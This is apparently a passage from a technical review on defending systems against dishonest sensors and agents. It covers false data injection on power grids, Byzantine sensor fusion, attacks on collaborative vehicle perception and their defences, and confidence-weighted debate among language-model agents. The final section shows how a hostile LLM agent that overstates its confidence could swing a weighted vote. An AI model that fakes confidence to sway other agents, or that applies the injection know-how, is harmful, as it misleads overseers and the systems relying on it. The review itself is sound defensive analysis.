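An attacker can need very few meters. Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on five standard test grids, the largest with 300 buses and 1,122 meters. An attacker who could choose which meters to compromise needed only four in every grid, because each state variable affects only the meters near it. Finding those four took about a tenth of a second in the largest grid. When the attacker controlled a random 30% of the meters, an attack was possible about 60% of the time on the 300-bus grid and 10% of the time on a 118-bus grid. Changing one particular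 state variable by a chosen amount required compromising at most 27 meters on the 300-bus grid.

An attacker who cannot match H exactly can still exploit the alarm's tolerance, as the careful liar did. Liu and colleagues found that this did more damage in larger grids, but all their results come from simulations of the linear model. They acknowledge that the model becomes inaccurate for large grids, where the attacks may have less effect, and that experienced operators might notice something odd.

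### Protecting some of the meters

The same algebra shows how to stop the attack. Suppose the attacker cannot alter a certain set of meters, and let H_P be the rows of H for those meters. The attacker then needs a nonzero change c with H_P c = 0. If the protected meters determine the whole state on their own, no such c exists. A set that does this must contain at least as many meters as there are state variables, and *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that protecting such a set is necessary as well as sufficient.

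At the junction, protecting two meters is enough because their readings determine the third. If only the incoming meter were protected, an attacker could still raise one outgoing reading and lower the other by the same amount. The 300-bus grid would need about 300 of its 1,122 meters protected.

Dán and Sandberg doubt that an operator could install that many encrypted devices quickly, and ask how to use fewer. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the attacks that need the fewest meters and protects a site that appears in most of them. If one device secures all the readings from a substation, complete protection needs far fewer devices than there are state variables. Every substation must then have a device or be next to one that does, but this alone does not guarantee protection. *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* (2011) also chooses which meters to protect one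 at a time, because finding the best set is too complex.

*Detection of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Systems* (2023) reports that, in a partly protected grid, adding the locations of secured sensors to a detector raised the probability of detection by up to 30% at the same rate of false alarms. But encryption protects readings only in transit, so if an attacker has taken over the meter itself, the control centre receives false readings that are correctly encrypted.

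### How many liars a system can tolerate

Without protected sensors, the receiver can only look for the state that best explains all the readings. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) worked out when this is possible. They let false readings be any size and assume only that at most q of the p sensors are under attack, and that these sensors stay the same throughout.

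Suppose that only 2q sensors would give different readings in state A than in state B. The true state is A, and an attacker makes q of those sensors report what they would in state B. Of the 2q readings, q then match each state, and the receiver can't tell from the data which group is false. Correcting q false readings therefore requires that any change of state affect more than 2q sensors. Fawzi and colleagues prove that this condition is also sufficient when the sensors have no ordinary noise.

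Collecting readings over time helps, because a sensor whose readings are the same for two states now may give different readings a few steps later, as the system evolves. But the receiver cannot correct an attack on half or more of the sensors, however long it collects readings. For "almost all" linear systems, it can correct an attack on any number fewer than half, so a system with five sensors can tolerate two false ones.

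The exceptions to "almost all" matter in practice. They have probability zero for randomly chosen coefficients, but a power grid is not random, and most of the entries in H are zero. In the 300-bus grid, one state variable affects only four meters. Since 2q must be less than four, q can be at most 1, so the control centre cannot guarantee to correct more than one false meter out of 1,122 from a single set of readings. It can still detect some attacks that it cannot correct, because the undetectable attacks Liu and colleagues found needed four meters.

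Engineers can sometimes redesign a system to tolerate more corrupted sensors. Fawzi and colleagues show that a local controller with access to uncorrupted measurements can usually steer the system so that a remote monitor can tolerate the maximum number of corrupted sensors, with little loss of control performance.

Identifying the compromised sensors is a separate difficulty, because the ideal method looks for the smallest set of them that would explain the data, and the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of sensors. Fawzi and colleagues instead find the state that minimises the total size of the discrepancies between the readings and what that state predicts, which computers can do efficiently. This corrects for q compromised sensors only under a stricter condition: for any change of state, every group of q sensors must account for less than half of the total response.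 A small minority of very sensitive sensors can therefore make a system fragile.

### Medians and trimmed means

When equally sensitive sensors all measure one number, the median minimises the total discrepancy. For the reports of 9.8, 10.0, 10.2 and 15 m, the median is 10.1 m, and it would still be 10.1 m if the liar reported a kilometre. With two liars at 15 m and the same three honest agents, the median is 10.2 m, whereas the rule that removed the report with the largest residual kept only the liars.

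A trimmed mean gives a similar guarantee. If at most f agents lie, the fusion centre discards the f highest and f lowest readings and averages the rest. If a false reading survives, at most f − 1 of the f readings discarded above it can be false, so at least one honest reading is higher. By the same argument, at least one is lower. The result therefore lies within the range of the honest readings. With one liar among four agents, the trimmed mean is also 10.1 m.

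Keeping the estimate within the range of honest readings is a weak guarantee when those readings are far apart. If three honest sensors report 5, 10 and 15 m, an attacker who controls a fourth can move the median anywhere from 7.5 to 12.5 m. These methods also ignore real differences in precision, so a very good sensor counts no more than a poor one. Even if all the sensors are honest and equally good, the median of many readings with normally distributed errors has a variance about 57% greater than that of their mean.

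The median also does not provide an uncertainty estimate. The fusion centre cannot use the inverse-variance formula to get one, because that formula relies on the sensors' reported variances, which the median was meant to ignore. It could instead use sensor accuracies it measured before deployment, but the estimate would then not reflect rain, damage or other changes since.

All of these methods fail when half of the sensors are Byzantine. The same limit appears when sensors have to decide whether something is present. *Capacity of Cooperative Fusion in the Presence of Byzantine Sensors* cites an earlier proof that the error probability falls exponentially with the number of sensors only if fewer than half of them are Byzantine.

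In a network without a fusion centre, the limit can be much lower. Agents there repeatedly average their values with their neighbours' until they agree, a process called consensus. *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems* (Yemini, Nedić and colleagues, 2021) cites a classical result that honest agents can always agree only if the liars number less than half of the network's connectivity, which is the number of separate paths that link any two agents. A hundred robots in a ring have a connectivity of 2, so the network cannot guarantee agreement with even one liar, although 99% of the robots are honest.

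### Trust from a second channel

When agents can check reports only against other agents' reports, a lying majority prevails. Yemini and colleagues get around this limit by adding evidence from outside the reports. When robots communicate by radio, a receiver can measure the signal's direction and strength as well as read the message. Earlier work by some of the same researchers used this to detect Sybil attacks, in which one attacker pretends to be many agents. Messages from a single transmitter arrive with very similar signal profiles, whatever identities the attacker claims.

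Yemini and colleagues assume that each message comes with a trust score between 0 and 1. A score above ½ suggests a legitimate sender and one below ½ a malicious sender, but any single score may be wrong. The honest agents at first only collect scores. They then start averaging with only the neighbours they currently classify as trustworthy, and continue to update the scores.

To see why waiting helps, suppose each score is correct 70% of the time, independently of the others, and an agent classifies a neighbour by the majority of the scores it has collected for that neighbour. The agent misclassifies the neighbour 16% of the time after five scores and 2.6% of the time after 21. These error rates do not depend on the number of liars in the network.

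Yemini and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the scores, the honest agents reach agreement with probability one, even when the number of liars exceeds half of the network's connectivity. The honest agents classify every neighbour correctly after some finite time. The value they agree on may still be wrong, because a liar they trust in early rounds shifts the average and later rounds do not undo the shift. The likely size of the error shrinks exponentially with the length of the initial waiting period. The maximum error also depends on a known limit on the values agents may send, since receivers can reject anything larger as a lie.

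The proof assumes informative trust scores rather than an honest majority, and whether the scores are informative depends on the type of attack. Signal profiles can expose one radio transmitting under twenty identities, but they give no reason to distrust a robot that sends a false distance from its own radio under its own identity. Yemini and colleagues suggest cameras, lidar and radar as other sources of trust scores. Their theory would apply to any source that meets its conditions, but they do not construct scores from these sensors. The waiting period is also a problem for a car that meets another car for the first time at a junction and has only seconds to decide.

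### Trust from overlapping views

Agents that can see some of the same objects can check one another directly. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) describes a system for this, the Multi-Agent Trust Estimator (MATE). Vehicles and roadside sensors at a city junction report the objects they detect to a central computer, which estimates how far to trust each agent and each reported object. Some earlier methods for detecting malicious vehicles assumed that the receiving vehicle's own data were safe. MATE instead estimates trust for every agent, but it assumes that the central computer is honest.

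MATE represents trust in an agent as a Beta distribution, a probability curve on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. They act as counts of good and bad evidence, and the average trust is α/(α + β). Ten times a second in the experiments, the system goes through four steps:

1. It moves each trust estimate slightly back toward its starting value or makes it less certain, since an attacker may have taken over an agent in the meantime.
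2. It compares what each agent reported with what the agent should have seen. To do this it needs the agent's field of view, which the agent works out by tracing its laser beams to the first obstacle. An agent whose view is blocked by a lorry does not lose trust for missing a pedestrian behind it.
3. It turns each comparison into a value v and a confidence c, both between 0 and 1, and adds cv to α and c(1 − v) to β.
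4. It multiplies the agent's influence on the fused estimate by the agent's average trust, raised to an adjustable power.

An object loses trust when agents that should see it do not report it, and an agent loses trust when it reports objects that have little trust. Suppose an agent starts with α = β = 1, an average trust of 0.5, and reports a phantom car in ten successive frames. Ignoring step 1, if each comparison has a value of 0.1 and a confidence of 1, α rises to 2 and β to 10, and average trust falls to 0.17. Hallyburton and Pajic also let bad evidence count for more than good, because trust should be harder to gain than to lose. If bad evidence counts three times as much, average trust falls to 0.07 instead.

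In the earlier distance example, the honest agents' estimate is 10 m. The liar's report of 15 m with a variance of 0.01 would ordinarily move it to 14.85 m. If the system multiplies the liar's influence by 0.17, the estimate moves only to 10.8 m, and at 0.07 to 10.3 m. The false variance still has an effect, but the liar's record limits it. Repeated reports from the liar would still pull the estimate toward 15 m unless the honest agents also kept reporting.

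Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE in CARLA, a driving simulator, on junction scenes with four agents each. They added attacks to the recorded data by inventing objects, deleting real ones or shifting their positions, and randomized the details to produce hundreds of variations. In one case study, two of the four agents reported phantom objects that drifted at random. MATE identified compromised agents with nearly 90% accuracy. It also removed 94% of the extra error that the attacks caused, by a measure that combines errors in the position and number of objects.

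These are strong results, but the simulated attacks were drawn at random, and none was tailored to MATE. A tailored attack could target the field of view, which each agent reports about itself. An agent hiding a pedestrian could report that its view was blocked and so avoid losing trust. Hallyburton and Pajic's simulated attacks changed only the detected objects.

There is also no proof that the trust estimates settle on the right values. MATE alternates between updating trust in agents and trust in objects, each of which depends on the other. Standard convergence results do not apply because an attack can begin at any time, though the estimates did settle quickly in the experiments. MATE also uses agreement between agents as evidence, which lying agents can supply themselves, unlike a radio signal's profile. If most of the agents with a view of a street report the same phantom car, MATE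 will lower its trust in an honest agent that does not see it. Hallyburton and Pajic suggest giving a few well-secured agents a high starting trust so that they can outweigh a dishonest majority, which again relies on protected sensors.

MATE also needs overlapping views. At the junction with the parked lorry, only the second car can see the hidden stretch of road, so no other agent can confirm or contradict its report that the road is empty. A roadside camera that also covered that stretch would allow a comparison. Without one, the first car can judge the second only by its past reports or by how well it describes places both can see, and a careful attacker would keep both accurate.

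## Connected vehicles that share sensor data

When the two cars at the junction share sensor data, a neural network usually merges it. Unlike a fusion centre, the network has no stated variances to weight the data by. It learns from examples how to use a neighbour's data, and in most of those examples the neighbours are honest.

### Raw data, features or finished detections

The cars in these studies carry lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. A car can send the points themselves (early fusion), features (intermediate fusion) or finished detections, which are boxes drawn around objects (late fusion). Sharing features works as follows:

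1. Each car turns its points into a grid map seen from above, and the first part of its network compresses this into a smaller grid of numbers, the feature map.
2. The receiving car shifts and rotates each incoming map to match its own position and heading.
3. It merges the maps, either by averaging them or with learned weights.
4. The rest of the network turns the merged map into boxes, each with a class and a probability.

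According to *CP-uniGuard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025), sharing raw sensor data usually gives the most precise results but needs the most bandwidth. Sharing only finished detection boxes needs less bandwidth but makes the results more uncertain. In most research, vehicles share features extracted from the data as a compromise.

The type of data a car sends also determines how hard the data is to forge. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) calls attacks on shared boxes trivial, because the attacker only has to add or change a box. An attacker on raw data must build a false point cloud. Features are the hardest to forge, because the false numbers must still produce the intended boxes after the receiver merges them with feature maps from honest cars. This usually requires full knowledge of the network, which *Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) assumes attackers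 have because all the cars share one detector.

### An uncertainty estimate that trusts its neighbours

In *Uncertainty Quantification of Collaborative Detection for Self-Driving*, Su, Li and colleagues (2022) describe their method, Double-M Quantification, as the first to estimate uncertainty for collaborative detection. It starts with a variance head, which outputs an ellipse around each corner of a bounding box to show where the true corner may lie. A covariance matrix, Σ̂, describes the ellipse.

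A variance head captures only noise in the data, so the method adds a second step, the moving-block bootstrap, to estimate how much the model itself may be wrong:

1. Train the detector, then cut the training recordings into overlapping blocks of consecutive frames. Successive frames resemble each other, and the blocks preserve this.
2. Draw blocks at random, with repeats, until they contain about as many frames as the original recordings, and retrain the detector on them.
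3. Run the detector on separate validation recordings and store its error at every corner. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
4. Compute two fixed matrices. Σₑ is the covariance of all the stored errors, and Σₐ is the average covariance that the variance head predicted on the validation recordings.

On the road, the uncertainty of a corner is

Σₑ + ½Σₐ + ½Σ̂.

All the repetition takes place before the car is in use, so each new frame needs only one pass through the network.

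Su and colleagues tested the method on V2X-Sim, a simulated dataset that several of the later studies also use. It has 100 scenes, each showing 20 seconds of traffic at a junction at five frames a second, with two to five connected cars. Their main detector was DiscoNet, which shares features and learns which regions of a neighbour's map to use. They scored the estimates by negative log-likelihood, which is low when the predicted ellipses match the actual errors. DiscoNet scored 5.1 with the full method, 10.0 with the variance head alone and 13.8 with the bootstrap alone. (The paper's headline fourfold improvement comes from a comparison with the bootstrap alone on a single car.)

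Sharing features improved the uncertainty estimate compared with a car on its own, which scored 6.9. Sharing raw data gave the most accurate detections but the worst uncertainty score, 8.0.

Su and colleagues list unfamiliar objects, sensor noise and bad weather as causes of uncertainty, but not dishonest senders. The two fixed matrices in their uncertainty estimate describe errors made when neighbouring vehicles were honest. Only the estimate's last term, ½Σ̂, depends on the current messages, which limits both how much an attacker can change the estimate and how much the estimate can reveal about an attack.

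For example, if Σₑ is 0.09 m² for one coordinate of a corner and Σₐ and Σ̂ are each 0.04 m², the total is 0.13 m², a standard deviation of 0.36 m. An attacker who drives Σ̂ to zero reduces this only to 0.33 m, so it cannot produce the near-certainty that Ledda and colleagues produced in ensembles. But if the same message also moves the corner by 2 m, the error is six standard deviations. Σₑ, which represents the model's lack of knowledge, is the same for every object and cannot rise when the input is unusual.

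### Training on attacked messages

Huang and colleagues identify this trust in shared data as the gap in earlier work. Their method, Trusted Uncertainty Quantification in Collaborative Perception (TUQCP), combines adversarial training, a variance head and conformal prediction. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Pick some of the neighbours at random to act as attackers, and use PGD to alter what they share so that the detector misclassifies objects. The main experiments use 25 steps of 0.1 and a limit of 0.5 on the total change.
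2. Run the detector on the merged data. It outputs boxes and classes, and the variance head outputs a σ for every coordinate of every corner.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the ordinary detection losses plus the variance head's usual loss (the Gaussian loss).
4. After each round of training, use the validation scenes to compute the conformal threshold q for a 10% error rate. Each coordinate's interval then extends qσ to either side of the prediction.

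They tested TUQCP on V2X-Sim with six agents, two of which were attackers with full knowledge of the system. They measured accuracy by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones. A predicted box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the total area the two cover. This is a loose standard, since a box for a car 4 m long and 2 m wide can be 1.3 m too far forward, or 0.67 m too far to one side, and still count.

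The results for DiscoNet, at an overlap of 0.5, were:

| Version of DiscoNet | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.84 | 25.27 |
| With variance head | 68.82 | 40.94 |
| With variance head and adversarial training | not reported | 45.12 |
| Full TUQCP | 54.48 | 47.74 |

The full method recovers about half of the accuracy the original detector loses under attack, but it lowers accuracy by 16 points when there is no attack.

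Huang and colleagues summarise their results as an 80.41% improvement in accuracy under attack. This is a relative gain, and it equals the average over the five collaborative detectors they tested, at overlaps of 0.5 and 0.7. For DiscoNet at 0.5, a rise of 22 points from a very low base counts as an 89% improvement. They also tested a detector that uses only one car's data, and including it would have lowered the average to 74%.

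If attacks are rare, TUQCP's loss on clean data outweighs its gain under attack. If we treat average precision as though it could be averaged over frames, TUQCP beats the original DiscoNet only when more than about 42% of frames are under attack. A safety engineer might still prefer TUQCP, because one missed pedestrian can matter more than many slightly misplaced boxes, but we can't tell from average precision whether that choice would be right.

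### Which component raised the accuracy?

The variance head alone accounts for most of the gain, nearly 16 points, without any training on attacked data. Huang and colleagues do not identify the reason. The Gaussian loss might make the detector learn less from extreme errors and so depend less on fragile features. Or training with the extra head might have made the network's gradients less useful to PGD, in which case a different attack could undo the gain. Attacking a second network and sending the altered features to the first would help distinguish these explanations.

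The paper attributes a rise in accuracy under attack, from 45.12 to 47.74, to conformal prediction. But conformal prediction only multiplies σ by a constant, q, which cannot change a box's position or class. The gain must have come from something else that changed in training. The loss function, as printed, does not contain q, but the paper describes the training data as the training and validation scenes together, so the version with conformal prediction may have learned from ten extra scenes. It could also have been a better training run.

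Other results suggest that training was unstable. With a limit of 0.1 on the training attack, DiscoNet scored 41.43 on clean data, 13 points lower than with a limit of 0.5, although a weaker attack should interfere less with learning. With a limit of 0.9, it scored 17.70 under attack. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the attack, but the model scored 17.71 without an attack, so the training had failed. Given differences this large, the 2.6 points credited to conformal prediction are weak evidence that it helps.

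The tests of other attacks are also narrow, because all three used PGD and differed only in the loss it was set to increase. The attack on box positions left accuracy at 54.08, almost the same as without an attack. The attack on classes and positions together gave the same accuracy as the attack on classes alone, 47.74.

Li and colleagues tested a collaborative detector trained against PGD. It scored 75.6 under PGD but only 43.2 under Carlini and Wagner's attack, below the 64.1 the car would have scored using only its own sensor data.

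### Is the uncertainty estimate right under attack?

None of the reported attacks targets the uncertainty estimate. An attacker with full knowledge of TUQCP could optimize for a lower σ while moving the box, as in the overconfidence attacks on single networks. The attackers in the paper have this knowledge but do not use it, so the tests do not show how well the estimate withstands an adaptive attack.

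Huang and colleagues report two measures of uncertainty, the Gaussian loss and the negative log-likelihood. Lower values mean better estimates. The formulas differ only by a constant of about 0.92, so they amount to one measure, although in a few rows the printed difference has the wrong size or sign. Under attack, the score falls from about 803 with the variance head alone to 468 with the full method.

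A score of 468 is still very poor. Taken at face value, it means that the squared error averages more than 900 times the predicted variance, equivalent to an error of about 30 predicted standard deviations. The score is 418 without an attack, so most of the overconfidence is present even then. A minority of badly misplaced boxes could account for much of this average, so it does not show how often the intervals contain the true values.

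Coverage would answer that question directly, but the paper reports none, either with or without an attack. It quotes the standard guarantee of 90%, which is hard to apply here for several reasons:

- The algorithm attacks the training scenes but not the validation scenes from which it computes q. Attacked test messages are therefore not exchangeable with the calibration data.
- If the network also learned from the validation scenes, its errors there are probably smaller than on new scenes, and q is too low even without an attack.
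- The ten validation scenes contain 1,000 frames, but frames a fifth of a second apart show almost the same traffic. The threshold rests on something closer to ten independent examples than to 1,000.

The guarantee would in any case apply to only one coordinate at a time. A box seen from above has four corners with two coordinates each. If each of the eight intervals contains the true value 90% of the time and the errors are independent, as the paper assumes, all eight contain their true values at once only 43% of the time.

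Robust conformal methods or calibration on attacked validation scenes could help with the first of these problems. Reporting coverage on the existing test scenes, with and without the attack, would take almost no extra work.

### Would the car do better alone?

A car can always ignore its neighbours, so a defence is worth having only if it works better than doing that. Huang and colleagues tested a single car, which scored 22.45 under attack and 31.46 with TUQCP. But in those tests the attacker altered the car's own data, which a dishonest neighbour cannot do by sending messages. The defence should be compared with a single car that is not under attack, but the paper does not report that car's score.

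Su and colleagues report that a single car on the same dataset scores 46.50 at an overlap of 0.5 and 41.29 at 0.7. Under attack, DiscoNet with TUQCP scores 47.74 and 42.08, so using data from neighbouring cars adds about one point.

Even this small advantage may not be real, because the two groups' setups differ. Su and colleagues' DiscoNet scored 66.60 on clean data, about four points less than Huang and colleagues' version. Relative to the clean DiscoNet score in each paper, the single car keeps 70% of the accuracy and the attacked TUQCP system keeps 67%, so by this measure the car would do slightly better without the other vehicles' data.

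With TUQCP and under attack, three of the other detectors score 5 to 7 points above Su and colleagues' single car. The detector that shares raw data scores 53.61, and V2VNet and CoMamba, which share features, score 51.65 and 52.51. A fourth, When2com, scores only 29.50, far below the single car, even though Huang and colleagues used a smaller limit of 0.3 on the attack.

### Finding the liars and leaving them out

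TUQCP merges every message and tries to limit the damage, while other defences, such as the filter for shared calibration data, try to find and exclude dishonest neighbours. Later defences of this kind follow the approach of ROBOSAC, a 2023 method by Li and colleagues. The receiving car first detects objects using only its own data. It then picks a random group of neighbours, merges their features with its own and compares the resulting boxes with its original ones. If the two sets are similar enough, it accepts the merged result. Otherwise it tries another group, and if it reaches its limit on attempts, it uses its own detections.

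If a share η of the neighbours are dishonest, the chance of finding at least one honest group of size s in N attempts is, according to the paper,

1 − [1 − (1 − η)ˢ]ᴺ.

With one liar among five neighbours, the formula gives a 99% chance that at least one of seven randomly drawn groups of three contains no liar. This is slightly too high for a small team, because the formula treats each group member as an independent draw. Only four of the ten possible groups exclude the liar, so the true chance is 97%. With two liars, only one of the ten groups is honest. The formula gives 19 attempts for a 99% chance, but the true chance is 86%, which is also what Li and colleagues measured.

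In a test on one V2X-Sim scene with one attacker among five neighbours, average precision was 39.7 without a defence and 77.3 with ROBOSAC. The car scored 63.5 alone, so using the neighbours' data was clearly worthwhile in this scene with the defence in place. Each merged detection took 27 milliseconds on the graphics processor used in the test. A frame lasts 200 milliseconds, which left time for about seven attempts, and ROBOSAC needed fewer than three on average.

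ROBOSAC works best when the car knows what share of its neighbours are attackers. It can estimate this share by starting with all of them and trying smaller groups, but it assumes that the share stays fixed. CP-uniGuard, by Hu and colleagues, doesn't need to know the share. It repeatedly splits the neighbours in half. If a half agrees with the car's own detections, the car accepts every neighbour in it. If not, the car splits that half again, until it has isolated every attacker or found enough honest neighbours.

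With five neighbours, CP-uniGuard needed 6.7 checks on average, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC when ROBOSAC was given the share of dishonest neighbours. The CP-uniGuard paper states that its method needs fewer checks at every share, but when four of the five neighbours were dishonest, it needed 8.0 checks and ROBOSAC needed 4.7. Checking the neighbours one at a time would take five checks. Splitting neighbours into groups reduces the number of checks when there are many neighbours and few are dishonest, which is not the typical situation at a junction.

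The reported speed is also a concern. Identifying which of five agents was sending false data took 1.71 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 24 m in that time. Checking the agents one by one took 1.55 seconds on the same hardware, so the splitting does not cause most of the delay.

CP-uniGuard scored 80.4 under PGD and ROBOSAC scored 77.9, but the scores may not be directly comparable. All the figures for ROBOSAC and the other baselines match those Li and colleagues published in 2023. Li and colleagues limited the attack to a change of 0.5, whereas Hu and colleagues state a limit of 0.1. ROBOSAC was also set to use three of the four honest neighbours, while CP-uniGuard can use all four, which alone could explain the difference.

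CP-uniGuard's proven error bound is weaker than the paper suggests. The bound is the combined error rate of a single check, times the number of malicious agents, times the rounded-up log₂ of the number of agents. For a combined error rate of 1%, 10 malicious agents and 100 agents, the formula gives 0.01 × 10 × 7, or 70%, but Hu and colleagues give about 2%.

The method was also tested on DAIR-V2X, which contains real recordings. It scored 58.3 under PGD, close to the 59.4 achieved without an attack, while ROBOSAC scored 42.2 and adversarial training 50.2. These results are encouraging, but without a score for the car alone, it is unclear how much of the benefit from neighbours' data remains under attack.

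### When the receiving car's own data may be false

ROBOSAC and CP-uniGuard both assume that the receiving car's own detections are trustworthy. An attacker could falsify them by firing a laser at the car's lidar. CP-uniGuard might then exclude honest neighbours because their detections disagree with the car's.

*All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the previous frame as the reference instead of the car's own view. Similarity is the number of boxes that match between the two frames, divided by the number of distinct boxes across both. A frame's similarity to the previous one is about 0.8 without an attack and rarely exceeds 0.3 under attack.

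Pseudo-Random Bayesian Inference (PRBI) divides the vehicles, including the receiver, into two groups in each frame and checks each group's merged result against the last frame that passed. It counts how often each vehicle's group passes. With one liar, one of the two groups fails each time, so half of the checks pass. Two liars placed at random fall into different groups half of the time, which makes both groups fail, so only a quarter of the checks pass. In general, the pass rate with k liars is about 1/2ᵏ, and PRBI uses this rate to estimate k. It then marks as suspects the k vehicles whose groups pass least often. To speed this up, it puts the current suspects together in one group instead of dividing the vehicles purely at random.

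The number of checks stays nearly constant as the group grows, at 2.5 per frame on average. Yu and colleagues report that PRBI restores detection precision to between 79.4% and 86.9% of its level before the attack. The price of trusting nobody seems to be some accuracy, as this comparison suggests:

| Defence | Reference | Accuracy kept under attack | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROBOSAC | The car's own view | 95%, with one liar among five neighbours | 2.7 per frame on average |
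| CP-uniGuard | The car's own view | 98%, possibly under a weaker attack | 4.8 to 8.0 for five neighbours |
| PRBI | The previous frame | 79% to 87% | 2.5 per frame on average |

For the first two methods, the percentage is the score under attack divided by the score when all neighbours are honest. A car working alone in Li and colleagues' scene keeps 78%, only slightly below the low end of PRBI's range, although the tests differ.

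PRBI does not need a trusted vehicle, but it assumes that the first frame is entirely correct. It also needs time to gather evidence. In a test with five vehicles and random groups, the pass rate took 21 to 40 frames to settle, or four to eight seconds at V2X-Sim's frame rate. Until then, the method excludes vehicles that have never passed, which gives the car some protection.

Li and colleagues had also tried using the previous frame as a reference to save computing time. This raised ROBOSAC's speed from 14.2 to 19.2 frames a second but lowered its success rate from 98% to 85%.

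### A lie that agrees with everything the car can see

The attacks in these tests are designed to cause as many detection errors as possible, so they change much of the scene at once. All three defences are designed to detect that kind of change, but at the junction, an attacker needs to change only one object.

Suppose the first car sees nine objects and the second car can also see a pedestrian behind the lorry. An honest message adds a tenth box, so nine of the ten distinct boxes match and the similarity is 0.9. A false message that adds a phantom pedestrian has the same effect. If the second car instead hides the real pedestrian, the merged result contains the same nine objects that the first car sees alone, so the similarity is 1, higher than for the honest message.

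Comparing with the previous frame doesn't solve this. If the attacker removes the pedestrian who was in that frame, the similarity is still 0.9, above the 0.8 expected under PRBI for honest traffic. An attacker could also move a box a little in each frame. If boxes match at an overlap of 0.5, a false car could drift by up to 1.3 m per frame, or 6.7 m per second at five frames a second, and still match.

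Li and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that subtle attacks might evade ROBOSAC, but knew of none. Two studies from 2026 describe attacks closer to this kind. One of them, *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, studies small changes to an object's position or heading and reports that checks on the whole scene miss them. Its defence examines the objects that matter most for safety one at a time. Average precision can miss the same changes, since a box 0.67 m too far to one side still counts as correct even if the error puts a car in the wrong lane.

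*Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes an attacker that chooses when and where to insert false objects, based on what the defences reveal about the regions where the cars are collectively uncertain. The paper reports that the attack lowered defences' success rates by up to 62% and ran at 29.9 frames a second. A system that shares its uncertainty so that others can use it may therefore also help an attacker find where false data is least likely to be noticed.

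In other respects, the older tests are harsher than real conditions. They give the attacker full knowledge of the detector, which would be harder to obtain if cars from different makers used different networks. The attacks are also slow. At 27 milliseconds per merged detection, TUQCP's 25-step attack would take at least 0.7 seconds, more than three frames. The 2026 result shows that faster attacks exist, but scores under a slow attack with full knowledge do not predict what would happen on a road.

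The three defences output a list of trusted neighbours, or the detections made with them, but no uncertainty estimate. A designer could add one with conformal prediction, after applying the same filter to the calibration scenes. If the filter missed an attack in at most 5% of cases, and the remaining neighbours resembled those in the calibration scenes, coverage would fall from 90% to no lower than 85%. Hu and colleagues report that error rates below 5% are achievable in practice, but they tested attacks that disrupt the whole scene. If a pedestrian is visible only to the attacking vehicle, the filter could miss the attack every time, and the calculation would then give no coverage guarantee.

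## Language-model agents that weigh each other's confidence

Agents built on large language models exchange text. Unlike cars that share detections, which can compare bounding boxes on a common map, these agents have no shared reference for checking a wrong answer that comes with a fluent explanation. Some systems therefore attach a confidence level to each agent's answer and give more confident agents more influence.

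### How a group reaches one answer

In multi-agent debate, several language models work on the same question. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MADBench*, divide the process into three stages:

1. Each agent proposes an answer with its reasoning and evidence.
2. Each agent reads the others' responses and revises its own, for one or more rounds.
3. The system turns the final responses into one answer.

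Some systems choose an answer by majority vote, and others weight each vote by the agent's confidence. In the system Liu and colleagues tested, a separate language model, the orchestrator, reads all the responses and decides.

*DebUnc* (Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang, 2024) distinguishes three ways to obtain an agent's confidence. The simplest is to ask the model to write a confidence number next to its answer. The second uses the probabilities the model gives to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answer. *Hear Both Sides* (2026), for example, averages the negative logarithm of these probabilities over the answer, so a lower score means more confidence. An answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.40, and one with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.99 scores 0.01. The third is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers have the same meaning.

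According to Yoffe and colleagues, repeated sampling generally works better than token probabilities but takes more computation. They cite one study in which stated confidence could beat token probabilities on models trained with human feedback, but another in which it did worse on GPT-3.

### What confidence added among honest agents

Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), in *ReConcile*, had ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 discuss a question for up to three rounds. Each model gave a confidence between 0 and 1, and the others saw it. The models tended to claim high confidence for everything, so the final vote used a rescaled weight:

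| Stated confidence | Weight of the vote |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 to just under 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 to just under 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Between 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 or lower | 0.1 |

On 100 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, the weighted vote was right 79.0% of the time, compared with 77.1% for a plain majority vote and 74.7% for taking the most confident model's answer. The gain over a majority vote was about two points, with standard deviations of about one point. Using three different models mattered more, since three copies of ChatGPT scored only 72.2%.

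The rescaling helps a hostile agent that lies about its confidence. Suppose two honest agents each claim 0.7 for the right answer and a hostile one claims 1.0 for the wrong answer. With the raw numbers as weights, the right answer wins by 1.4 to 1.0. Rescaling lowers the honest agents' weights to 0.3 each and leaves the hostile agent's at 1.0, so the wrong answer wins by 1.0 to 0.6. Chen and colleagues wanted the rescaling to separate real certainty from habitual overconfidence, but it gives the most weight to a claim of exactly 1.0, which is the easiest to fake.

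DebUnc computes each agent's uncertainty from its token probabilities instead of asking the agent how confident it is. It passes this uncertainty to the other agents in one of two ways. The first adds a confidence score from 1 to 10 to the prompt. The second changes the receiving model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. It divides the attention on each agent's response by that agent's uncertainty, then rescales the results to keep the total the same. If three responses start with equal attention and have uncertainties of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, their shares become 50%, 25% and 25%.

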